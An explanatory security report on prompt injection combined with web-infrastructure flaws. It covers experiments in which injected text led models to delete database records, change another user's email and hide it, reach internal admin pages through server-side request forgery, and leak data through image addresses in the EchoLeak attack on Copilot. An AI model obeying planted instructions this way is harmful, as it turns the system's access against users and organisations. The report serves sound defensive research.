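# Attacks that combine infrastructure flaws with prompt injection in language-model applications

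## How language-model applications work and where attackers can enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. On its own, it can only produce text, but developers now build LLMs into search engines, mail clients, help desks and programming tools, where other software gives the model documents to read and acts on what it writes. These LLM-integrated systems can have the same flaws as any web application, such as a missing login check or a database that anyone can access. They also have a weakness that older software lacked, called prompt injection, in which text from an attacker can make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's.

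In a combined attack, an ordinary security control fails, injected text manipulates the model, and the harm depends on both. Researchers have mostly studied these two weaknesses separately. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier surveys and found that those on language models tend to treat the model as the attacker's final target, while those on web security assume software with predictable behavior and clear trust boundaries.

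### One request from start to finish

A customer logs in to an online shop and asks its support assistant whether her order has shipped and whether she can still return it.

The shop's server puts the customer's question inside a longer text, the prompt, before sending it to the model. The prompt starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only orders and products, and never promise a refund. The server then adds descriptions of the tools the model may use. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial for security testers, gives the example of a support assistant with functions for managing users, orders and stock. After these descriptions, the server adds the earlier turns of the conversation, the new question, and any text it has retrieved as relevant, here the returns policy and the notes on the customer's last support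 ticket. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that working products also retrieve web pages, emails and product reviews.

The model cannot look up an order itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and supplies details such as the order number. For example, in the message format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, a model asked about the weather in San Francisco writes the name of a weather function and the city, then a special marker that signals a call. The developer's software halts the model at that marker, runs the function, and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the conversation as a message. It then sends the whole conversation through the model again, including the instructions, the question, the model's intermediate reasoning and the call, so that the model can write its answer.

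In the shop, the function queries the orders database. The database is a sink, a component where model output takes effect. The web page that shows the customer her answer is also a sink, because a browser may run a script or load an image that it finds in the page. In other applications, the sink is a command shell or an outgoing web request. PortSwigger warns that users may not know an application is making calls on their behalf, and recommends asking for their confirmation before each call.

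Each part of the request has a normal author, and each gives an attacker a different way in.

| Part of the request | Who normally writes it | How an attacker could write there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | By gaining write access to the place where the application stores it |
| User's message | The customer | By typing it as a customer, or by getting another program to submit it in the customer's name |
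| Retrieved text | Anyone whose pages, emails or tickets the application reads | By publishing or sending something the application will later fetch |
| Tool results | The service or database behind the tool | By altering a record or page that the tool returns |
| Tool calls and reply | The model | By manipulating the model through any of the parts above |

Retrieved text is the easiest way in for attackers, because these applications are built to read what outsiders write. Attackers can normally change the system prompt or send messages as another user only after a security control has failed.

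### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before a model can process a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, writes in its developer guide *Chat templates* that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The software marks the start of each user or assistant turn with control tokens, which show the model who is speaking. These markers are conventions that a model learns in training, and the guide gives an example of two chat models that expect different ones even though they were built on the same base model.

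Some model developers also train their models to prioritize instructions by their source. OpenAI's format ranks the sources in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so the model should follow the developer's instructions when a tool's output conflicts with them. In this format, the text that most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message. The training helps, but the ranking is a learned preference and, as Rijo notes, does not separate the sources from one another.

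Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers solved with parameterized queries. SQL, the language of many databases, puts commands and values in one line of text, so a web form that pasted a visitor's input into that line let the visitor write commands. In a parameterized query, the developer fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks for the values, which are sent separately and never interpreted as commands by the database engine. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is in sight for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no inherent distinction between instruction and data for a fix to enforce.

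Experiments support this, but they also suggest that the weakness can be reduced. A standard model initially converts a given word into the same list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed that by applying a fixed rotation to the numbers for every token of data, which labels the data from the model's first layer onward. The average success rate of indirect injections was 4.9 percent on one set, compared with 14.7 percent for ordinary models that had only markers and a written explanation of which parts were data. On another set, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 percent, so more than a quarter of those attacks still worked. The method also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. The shop can do this for its returns policy, but a general assistant often cannot do it for a document that the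 user pastes into the chat.

Role markers are a weak signal even inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that their representation of who is speaking depends largely on the style of the text, which outweighs the role marker when the two conflict. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where confusion about the speaker's role was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

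### Direct and indirect injection

If a model cannot reliably tell where a passage came from, anyone who can place text in the prompt can try to give it instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in material the model will read while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores job applications. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a line in a CV asking for approval. The tool passes the CV to the model as data, but the model treats the line as an instruction.

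Direct injection was reported first. According to Rijo, the security company Preamble disclosed it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, most of them at Preamble, described in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022) how a line of added text could make OpenAI's GPT-3 give a wrong label in a classification task. They also ran 40 handwritten prompts against three smaller models and reported success rates of 42.5 percent on BERT and 67.5 percent on RoBERTa and ALBERT. The GPT-3 result matters more today because the smaller models were trained to fill in missing words, so a changed label is weak evidence that they followed a command.

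Days later, the data scientist Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the effect with a translation task. The programmer Willison (2022) named it "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

In all these cases the attacker was also the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone else. Text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar on. They also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they establish that such attacks could work but provide little evidence of how often. The paper's more lasting contribution was to recognize the risk of giving models tools. Greshake and colleagues called the models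 "vulnerable gatekeepers to systems infrastructure" at a time when few products let a model do more than search and summarize.

Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies the term only to text from a third party, which excludes a user who attacks the application directly. Willison defines it by the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, whoever supplies the untrusted part. His broader definition suits combined attacks better because hostile text sometimes arrives through the channel that the application reserves for its user.

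Prompt injection has no complete fix as of late 2026, and OpenAI calls it "a long-term AI security challenge". Security therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

### The controls outside the model

An infrastructure control is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. Parameterized queries, for example, protect the shop's database as long as the model supplies only the values for a query the developer has written. If the developer lets the model write the whole query, parameterization no longer protects the database, and the permissions of the database account have to limit what the query can do.

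Authentication checks who is making a request, usually through a password, a session cookie or a secret key. In the shop, it ties the chat to one customer's account. A server that skips this check will answer anyone who finds its address.

Object-level authorization is narrower and determines whether a particular user may access a particular record. Developers forget it more easily because everything appears to work without it. A logged-in customer may read her own order, but she must not be able to read her neighbor's by changing a digit in the order number. In an LLM-integrated system, the function that fetches the order should perform this check using the identity from the login session, never a name or number that the model supplies. PortSwigger advises treating every function a model can call as if it were open to the public, and making the receiving application enforce access because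 the model cannot enforce its own limits.

A network boundary blocks access from the public internet to internal machines, such as databases and administration panels, but programs inside the boundary can still reach them. In server-side request forgery, an attacker controls which address one of these programs contacts, and can therefore reach internal machines through it. PortSwigger compares attacks on LLM-integrated systems to this technique because in both, the attacker uses a server to reach something that is not directly accessible.

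Two controls concern the browser, the origin check and the Content Security Policy (CSP). An origin check compares the source of an incoming message with a list of sites allowed to send it. If the check is missing or the list is too broad, a hostile page can pass off its messages as those of a trusted site. A CSP is a list, enforced by the browser, of the addresses from which a page may load material. Web developers adopted it mainly to defend against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs inside a page the victim trusts. It also limits exfiltration, the transfer of data to a place the attacker can read, by blocking requests to unlisted addresses. Even a request for an image can carry stolen text in its address, so one untrustworthy address on the list can undermine the protection.

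Separating credentials means giving each job its own keys, with only the access that job needs. A program that reads messages from strangers should not be able to reach the key that publishes a company's software. If the message-reading job and the publishing job share a machine or file store, an attacker who takes over the less protected job may also reach the publishing key.

### The confused deputy

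Suppose an office clerk holds a key to every cabinet in the records room. A visitor hands over an envelope and asks the clerk to swap it for the contents of drawer 12, which holds the payroll. The visitor isn't allowed a key to that drawer, but the clerk has one and makes the swap. Every lock worked, yet the clerk used legitimate authority for somebody who lacked it, which makes the clerk a confused deputy.

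The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were destroyed.

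Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with two sets of permissions, its own and its user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to require whoever names a file to also supply the permission to use it. The user then could not have directed the compiler to the billing file, because the user had no permission for that file to supply.

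A language model with tools is a deputy in the same position. The shop's assistant reads text from its developer, from the customer and from whoever wrote the retrieved documents, and it makes every database call with the shop's own access. In one respect its position is worse than the compiler's, because it receives all its requests in one running text, while the compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to put limits in ordinary software, where a manipulated model cannot remove them. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could not issue refunds while a stranger's product review was in the prompt.

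The rule is sound, but it makes assistants much less useful. People buy them so that one program can both read their incoming mail and act on it, which the rule forbids.

### Two directions of attack

Infrastructure flaws and prompt injection can combine in either order.

An infrastructure flaw can enable prompt injection by letting an attacker change what the model is told. A server without authentication might let an outsider edit the stored system prompt, or a missing origin check might let a hostile website submit messages as if the user had typed them. The attacker then has little need for clever wording, because the text arrives with the developer's or user's authority. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) note in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that an attacker who alters an application's instruction templates changes the model's behavior in every later conversation.

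Conversely, an attacker can use injected text to get past a control through the model. The attacker cannot query the orders database or contact an internal server directly, but the application can, and the control allows the request because it comes from a trusted program. Similarly, a page in the browser may display whatever the model wrote because its developers assume the application's own output is safe.

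Some attacks move in both directions between the model and the infrastructure around it. Injected text might lead a model to run a command that exposes a credential, which an attacker could then use to enter systems that aren't connected to any model. Singh and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which the model makes old web flaws more serious and weaknesses in the model spread into web applications.

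McHugh and colleagues call such combined attacks "hybrid threats" and argue that they systematically evade traditional security controls. This claim warrants some skepticism, because they work for Preamble, which develops defenses against prompt injection, and they concede that few studies have measured how often hybrid attacks succeed in the wild. One of their main examples is a script-injection flaw in the chat application of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. They say the application displayed model output without checking it for scripts, so there was no such control for an attack to evade.

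Jailbreaking means getting a model past its own safety training, for instance so that it writes something its maker forbids. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes a definition of Willison's under which the two differ because injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. A jailbreak that only produces text on the attacker's own screen has no outside effect and is not a combined attack. A server breach in which the thief copies a customer database and the model plays no part is not a combined attack either, even if it happens at an AI company.

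An attack is combined only if making the model immune to injection would have prevented the harm, and so would making every infrastructure control work as intended. This test is hard to apply when a designer deliberately gave the model broad powers. For example, a mail assistant may forward private messages because an incoming email contained instructions to do so, without breaking any rule that software enforced. Whether that counts as a failed control depends on whether the designer should have separated the power to read strangers' mail from the power to send the user's own.

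## Experiments on injected text that reaches databases and internal servers

An attacker's text can delete a record or contact an internal server only if another program carries out what the model writes. In the online shop, an outsider who cannot call the order-lookup function directly can still ask the assistant about someone else's order. The model then makes a tool call with that order number, and the function returns the record unless it checks who is asking.

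Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call this pattern an "LLM-mediated web attack". They argue that the model seldom creates the flaw but carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts model output, and that the damage is usually what the same flaw would cause in any web application. A comparison by Singh and colleagues is consistent with this. They searched a standard catalogue of software weaknesses for each of the ten main risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a community organization that publishes guidance on web security. Only misinformation had no counterpart, although one of the entries they matched to prompt injection is specific to language models.

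### Old flaws reached through a model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight classes of attack. They rely on published cases or studies for five and construct the other three by analogy.

| Attack | Sink | Missing check | Harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database engine | Limits on the queries the model may write | Attacker reads, changes or deletes records | Documented |
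| Cross-site scripting | Browser page | Encoding of model output before display | Attacker's script runs in the user's session | Documented |
| Template injection | Server program that fills in page templates | Separation of plain text from template code | Attacker runs commands on the server | Documented |
| Command injection | Command shell behind a tool | Validation of the tool's input | Attacker runs commands with the tool's privileges | Documented |
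| Insecure object reference | Record lookup | Object-level authorization | Attacker reads other customers' records | Documented |
| Server-side request forgery | Outgoing request | Restriction on destinations | Attacker reaches internal servers | Constructed, then tested |
| XML entity injection | Parser for XML, a structured document format | Ban on references to outside files | Attacker reads local files or reaches internal servers | Constructed |
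| Cross-site request forgery | Assistant's stored memory | Check on where a request came from | False information affects later conversations | Constructed |

The command-injection case shows most clearly how a model can give outsiders a way to reach an ordinary flaw. Snyk Labs, a security research group, found that a tool for running Amazon cloud commands passed its input to the command shell unsafely. Developers often run this tool on their own machines, where outsiders cannot reach it directly. But a developer's coding assistant can call the tool, and it also reads files from other people's code repositories. A hidden instruction in one of those files could alter the assistant's next call to the tool.

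The insecure object reference is a weaker example of prompt injection. It comes from one researcher's blog post about a shop's chatbot, which gave out email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and nothing limited how many a visitor could try. The researcher's requests were close to ordinary customer questions, so a model immune to injection might well have given the same answers. The lookup function would have blocked the requests if it had checked that each order belonged to the person asking.

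Server-side request forgery may be less hypothetical than the table suggests. *AI and LLM Security*, a blog by the security consultancy AppSec Labs, describes cases from 2025 in which a model built requests to internal services, including an account takeover that involved this kind of forgery. These are the firm's accounts of its own work, so they are weaker evidence than a registered vulnerability.

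### Questions that become database commands

Researchers have studied the database case longest. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) examines chatbots built with LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. LangChain sends the model the user's question and a description of the database's tables, and the model replies with an SQL query. LangChain runs the query, adds the results to the prompt, and asks the model for an answer in plain language. A developer can limit the chatbot to one query per question or set it up as an agent that runs several in turn.

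Pedro and colleagues built a job-listing site with such a chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave its database account permission to do anything. They selected seven attacks and ran each 30 times.

In three of the attacks, the chatbot with LangChain's standard prompt deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed users' personal details simply because someone asked. The researchers then added rules to the prompt, one forbidding queries that change data and one limiting each user to their own records. The rules stopped some simple attempts, including one that told the model to ignore its instructions, but more elaborate messages got past both rules in every run.

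The remaining two attacks were indirect and began with a job posting that anyone could submit through a web form. In one, the chatbot read the planted posting while answering another user and reported that no jobs existed. This worked in every run on the single-query chatbot and in 60 percent of runs on the agent. The other attack needed several queries, so it worked only on the agent, where it succeeded in all 30 runs. The posting led the agent to change another user's email address, which would let the attacker take over that account, and then to answer the original question as if nothing had happened.

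The researchers used the model's least random setting, so 30 runs of the same message mostly repeat one result. These rates show that a well-chosen message works reliably, but not how hard it is to find one.

Pedro and colleagues tried the four attacks on restricted prompts against six more models. At least three of the attacks worked on every model that was reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and they could not reproduce the email attack on it. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 changed the email address, but then either mentioned the change in their answer or repeated it endlessly. The researchers attributed this to confusion over complex instructions and saw no sign that the models had detected an attack.

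They then tested four defenses on a bookstore application with about two million reviews.

| Defense | Attacks it stopped | Added time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account for the chatbot | All four that altered or deleted stored data | Negligible | Does not stop one user from reading another's records |
| Software that rewrites each query to cover only the user's own records | Both that read other people's data | About 2 milliseconds | Developer must list the sensitive tables and conditions |
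| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | Both that read other people's data | Under 1 millisecond | Large amounts of data do not fit or cost too much |
| Second model that inspects query results | Both indirect attacks | About 0.4 seconds | An attacker can try to inject it too |

Together, the defenses stopped all seven attacks, but Pedro and colleagues repeated their original attacks without adapting them to the defenses. An adapted attack could also manipulate the second model, since it reads the same hostile text as the model it protects. This is less of a concern for the read-only account, because the database rejects a deletion however the attacker words the request.

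The false report that no jobs existed was the hardest to prevent, and only the second model detected it. The chatbot had run a permitted query and received the correct records, so the database had nothing to reject.

### The TicketOracle experiment

The prompt-to-SQL attacks date from 2023, and models have changed since. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models, including some that were recent flagships at the time, on attacks in which injected text reaches an outgoing web request instead of a SQL query.

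TicketOracle is a deliberately vulnerable web application that answers questions about concerts. Its assistant has a single tool, which runs on the server, requests web addresses supplied by the model, and returns the responses to the model. An administrative interface on the same machine lists users and can create or delete users and events. For protection, it accepts connections only from that machine, so a remote visitor cannot open it directly. But the tool's requests come from the same machine, and no software checks which addresses it requests, so the interface serves those requests too.

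The attacker in the experiment has no password and no access to the internal network. They can send chat messages and store text, such as a review, that the application attaches to an event. They know the assistant can fetch URLs, and they can guess the usual names of administrative pages.

Four of the five scenarios were direct attacks through the chat. The attacker tried to identify the services running on the server, to obtain user records, to delete something and receive confirmation, or to do the same through a page that returns an empty response. In the fifth scenario, the attacker planted an instruction in a review, and the assistant read it when a harmless user asked about the event.

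The researchers ran ten trials for each model and scenario. In most scenarios, they counted a trial as a success only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result in its reply. The empty page gave the assistant nothing to repeat, so they checked a server log instead. Requiring the assistant to repeat the result may undercount harmful requests, because a deletion takes effect when the request arrives, regardless of what the assistant says afterwards.

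The researchers also ran the planted-review attack against a version with a stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and events and instructed the model to refuse anything else. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Model | Finding services | User records | Confirmed deletion | Deletion, empty response | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
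| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same application was therefore easy to attack with one model and resisted every attempt with another. The models did not consistently resist the more harmful attacks better. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records but carried out the deletion every time the page returned a confirmation. Gemini 3 Pro also deleted in all ten trials with a confirmation but in none where the page returned nothing, although the effect on the application was the same. Success with direct attacks did not predict success with indirect ones. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 followed nearly every direct request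 but ignored the planted review in every trial.

The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. With the planted review, the figure under that prompt fell from 5 to 0 for GPT-oss and rose from 6 to 10 for Llama 3.3.

### How far the results can be trusted

All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, and each time the application sent the model the earlier turns, including its own refusals or compliance. The effect was visible in Claude Opus 4.6, whose refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words over the ten attempts to find services. The trials are therefore not independent, and the many scores of exactly 0 or 10 may partly reflect each model repeating its first decision.

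Even if the ten trials were independent, a score of 0 out of 10 would be compatible with an attack that works one time in four. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 26 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). Pooling the four direct scenarios gives 0 out of 40 and lowers the bound to about 7 percent, which would still be enough for an attacker who can easily retry. Pooling also assumes that the scenarios are equally hard and the trials independent.

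The successes are firmer evidence than the failures, because a single success is enough to show that a model can be led to an internal server. The ten successes against Llama under the stricter prompt show that a written rule did not stop the attack, but not that the rule made matters worse. If the trials were independent, a difference as large as that between 6 and 10 would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. When the researchers made the prompt stricter, they also added text to the planted review to get around the new list, and that text could explain the higher score.

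The list of allowed addresses was part of the prompt, and the model itself had to compare each address with it, so the experiment tested whether the model followed an instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian nevertheless write that the list catches unlisted addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. If the fetching tool had enforced the list, it would have rejected the internal address even after the model had accepted the planted review. The researchers recommend enforcing the list this way but did not test it in a third version of the application, which would have been the most useful comparison.

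TicketOracle also gave the models a fairly simple version of the problem. In every scenario, the attacker supplied the complete internal address, and the model only had to pass it on. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that forging requests through a model is more powerful than the classical technique because the attacker can describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the model to construct the request. TicketOracle did not test attacks of this kind, so its scores provide little evidence about them.

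The researchers also tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on the newer models, without success. They conclude that a plain instruction to disregard earlier ones no longer works reliably. This is probably right, but it adds little to the older results, since one such instruction had already failed against GPT-3.5 once the prompt contained a rule against changing data. The 2026 researchers did not try to refine their messages and do not report how many trials they ran. Progress has also been uneven, as Gemini 3 Pro's ten deletions show.

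A later experiment shows more clearly how much protection a model's refusals provide. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested whether a malicious user could still exploit 44 known flaws in twelve families of web applications through an AI agent. They used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, and attempted each request five times. They restored each application to its starting state before every attempt, and checked the application itself for the effect instead of trusting the agent's reply.

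In their main setup, with Claude Opus 5.5, 40 of the 44 flaws remained exploitable in at least one attempt. The other four could not be exploited because the interface gave the agent no way to perform a necessary operation or supply a necessary value. GPT-6.1 Sol also exploited 40, and Grok 4.7 exploited 38. Grok missed two more flaws because it made malformed calls or abandoned them, and similar errors spoiled some of its legitimate work. No flaw went unexploited because a model refused.

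Yang and Hu's results do not contradict the zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, because the attacks differed. Yang and Hu's attacker was the agent's own user, and the agent worked through normal business functions, while TicketOracle's attacks asked a shop-like assistant to open internal pages that had nothing to do with concerts. Yang and Hu also did not study indirect injection. Still, their results are a reason not to treat the TicketOracle zeros as a general property of models from these developers, since a newer model may carry out a harmful request that looks like ordinary business.

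### Do these attacks evade web defenses?

McHugh and colleagues claim that attacks of this kind systematically evade traditional security controls. According to its summary, the paper provides benchmark evidence that web firewalls, script filters and protections against forged requests fail, but it reports no new measurements of any of them. The paper also recommends methods for mitigating prompt injection that are patented by its authors' employer, Preamble, and two of the three authors are named as inventors on the patent. The claim could still be true, but its support comes only from the paper's examples.

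The main example is a flaw in DeepSeek that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in 2024 in Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*. Rehberger noticed that DeepSeek's chat page treated parts of the model's reply as page code. He then put an instruction in a text file that a user might upload for analysis. The model's reply contained a script that the browser ran, and the script could read the token that kept the user logged in. Anyone holding that token could take over the account. The demonstration displayed the token only on the user's own screen and did not send it to an attacker. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after its exchange with Rehberger.

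Some of this evidence supports McHugh and colleagues. Rehberger disguised the script because web firewalls often block text that matches a known attack, and many models refuse to repeat such text. The harmful code appeared only in the model's reply, so a filter that inspects what users send could miss it. A filter that looks for suspicious wording could also miss the attack, since an injected instruction can be ordinary prose. Parameterized queries do not help when the model writes the whole query.

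The argument fails for controls that act on the output. Output encoding converts characters that a browser would read as code into characters it only displays, whether a stranger or a model wrote them. McHugh and colleagues say that Content Security Policies (CSPs) let the script through because they treat AI-generated content as trusted, but a CSP has no such category. A strict CSP can also stop scripts written into the page from running, including any in a model's reply.

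Quarkslab, a security company, found the same flaw in a client's live system and described it in June 2026 using a mock medical assistant. The assistant's replies could contain scripts, and the page had no adequate content security policy to block them. The login cookie lacked the setting that keeps scripts from reading it. Any logged-in user could also open any stored conversation if they had its address. An ordinary user could therefore plant a script in their own conversation, send the link to an administrator, and take over the platform once the administrator clicked it.

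The attack worked because four ordinary protections were missing or badly configured. Quarkslab's most important recommendation was to validate and encode every reply from the model before using it, which would have stopped the attack at its first step. An ownership check would have prevented the administrator's browser from loading the conversation, and a properly protected cookie would have prevented the script from reading the login token.

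The evidence for conventional controls is limited. Pedro and colleagues tested theirs only against their own attacks, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not test their application and network defenses. The case for these controls rests mostly on how they work, which is enough for many of these attacks. Whether or not the attack is recognized, a read-only account cannot delete a table, and a server that cannot connect to an internal address cannot fetch data from it.

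### Validation at the sink

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its output before passing it on. The right check depends on where the output goes, because the same sentence can be harmless in a text message and dangerous in a database query.

For outgoing requests, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian would not let the model supply an address. In TicketOracle, the model would supply a concert's identifier, and the application would confirm that the concert exists and build the address itself. If a product does need to fetch addresses, the application should first convert each one to a standard form, since the same destination can be written in several ways. It should then reject internal destinations and check redirects, because a permitted page can forward a request to a forbidden one. Network rules that allow outgoing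 connections only to listed destinations provide a second barrier if this code has a mistake. The administrative interface should also require a login, even for requests from its own machine.

OWASP recommends parameterized queries for any database operation that involves model output. For applications where the model writes the query itself, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add read-only accounts, a list of tables the model may use, and software that analyzes each query's structure and rejects destructive operations.

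Yang and Hu's experiment gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of tighter interfaces. They compared three ways of giving Claude Opus 5.5 access to the same vulnerable applications. The first offered the original operations with all their inputs, and the second offered a tool for each common task. The third accepted only plain-language requests. A separate model on the server sorted these into a fixed set of tasks with typed fields, discarding any text that did not fit a field.

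| Interface | Flaws still exploitable, of 44 | Legitimate tasks supported, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original operations | 42 | 46 |
| One tool per task | 40 | 42 |
| Plain-language request with typed fields | 17 | 23 |

Much of the third interface's apparent security came from supporting fewer tasks, so Yang and Hu separately examined the 21 tasks that all three interfaces supported, which involved 17 flaws. Of these flaws, 16 were exploitable through the original operations, 15 through the task tools and 9 through the typed fields. In six of the eight cases that the typed fields prevented, the request reached the right function without the harmful value. Restricting inputs can therefore block attacks without removing a feature. However, the result depends on how Yang and Hu built the fields and on the model that filled them, and more than half of the flaws were still exploitable. The typed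 fields reduced the number of ways to reach a flaw but did not remove it from the application.

For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. Improper output handling fell from fifth in 2025 to last of the ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task requires, ranks third. Unchecked output may still be dangerous, since the ranking only compares risks with one another. But the emphasis on agency fits the experiments, because an output check cannot help when the application permits the harmful action.

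In one of Yang and Hu's cases, a flaw in a deliberately vulnerable practice application let customers get a refund without returning the item. The attacker asked the agent only for the final step, which did nothing when the researchers ran it alone. Without being told to, the agent first looked up the order and opened a return, and the refund went through. Every call was a normal operation with valid values, so checking each call's format would not have caught the attack. To prevent the refund, the shop's software needed to confirm that the item had come back.

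## Data theft from Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce through approved web addresses

A manipulated model can leak private data if something carries the data out of the application. In a chat application, the user's browser can do this. When a reply contains an image, the browser requests it from the image's web address. That address can include extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read the text in its log. If an attacker gets the model to write a customer's phone number into an image address, the browser sends the number to the server as soon as it displays the reply, even if the image doesn't exist. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

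The technique is common enough that Willison has tagged 45 posts on his weblog "exfiltration-attacks". A Content Security Policy (CSP) can block it. Microsoft and Salesforce both had one, but in 2025 security researchers still got data out of both companies' assistants through addresses that the policies approved.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before passing a question to the model, software searches the employee's email, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone can email an employee, so an outsider who can't use the company's Copilot can still supply text that it may later retrieve.

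Aim Labs, a security research group, found a way to exploit this, which it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), a report by the group's head, describes the attack. The researchers sent an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt, and wrote it into an image address, which the browser then requested.

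Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, so the researchers wrote the email to match many common workplace topics. The attack could expose only what was in the prompt at that moment, which included the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had just retrieved, but not the whole mailbox at once.

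Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's access to internal files on behalf of a stranger. Ravia proposes a more specific term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He also describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on a language-model application. Willison (2025) considers it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak does differ from earlier demonstrations, which usually needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could extract only limited data.

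### Why four safeguards did not stop it

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of theft. The email and the model's reply had to get past four safeguards.

The first was a classifier, a separate program that judges whether incoming text is an injection attempt. It was supposed to keep such text from reaching Copilot's model, but it did not flag the researchers' email. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic training examples. Injections vary so much in topic, tone, phrasing and language that a classifier trained on a limited collection will miss some.

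Microsoft also removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, so that an employee could not click on one that carried company data. But the filter missed some ways of writing a link that the software displaying the replies accepted, so those links still worked.

Outside images went through the same removal step, and the filter had the same gap. The consequences were worse because a browser loads images automatically, so the researchers no longer needed the employee to click a link.

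At first the CSP, the last safeguard, stopped the browser from requesting the image because the researchers' own server was not on Microsoft's list. The researchers then searched the roughly 30 approved entries for a service that would contact other addresses on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Microsoft's chat and meeting program, Teams, worked without an invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the list allowed, and the Teams server passed it on to the researchers' server with the stolen data still in the address.

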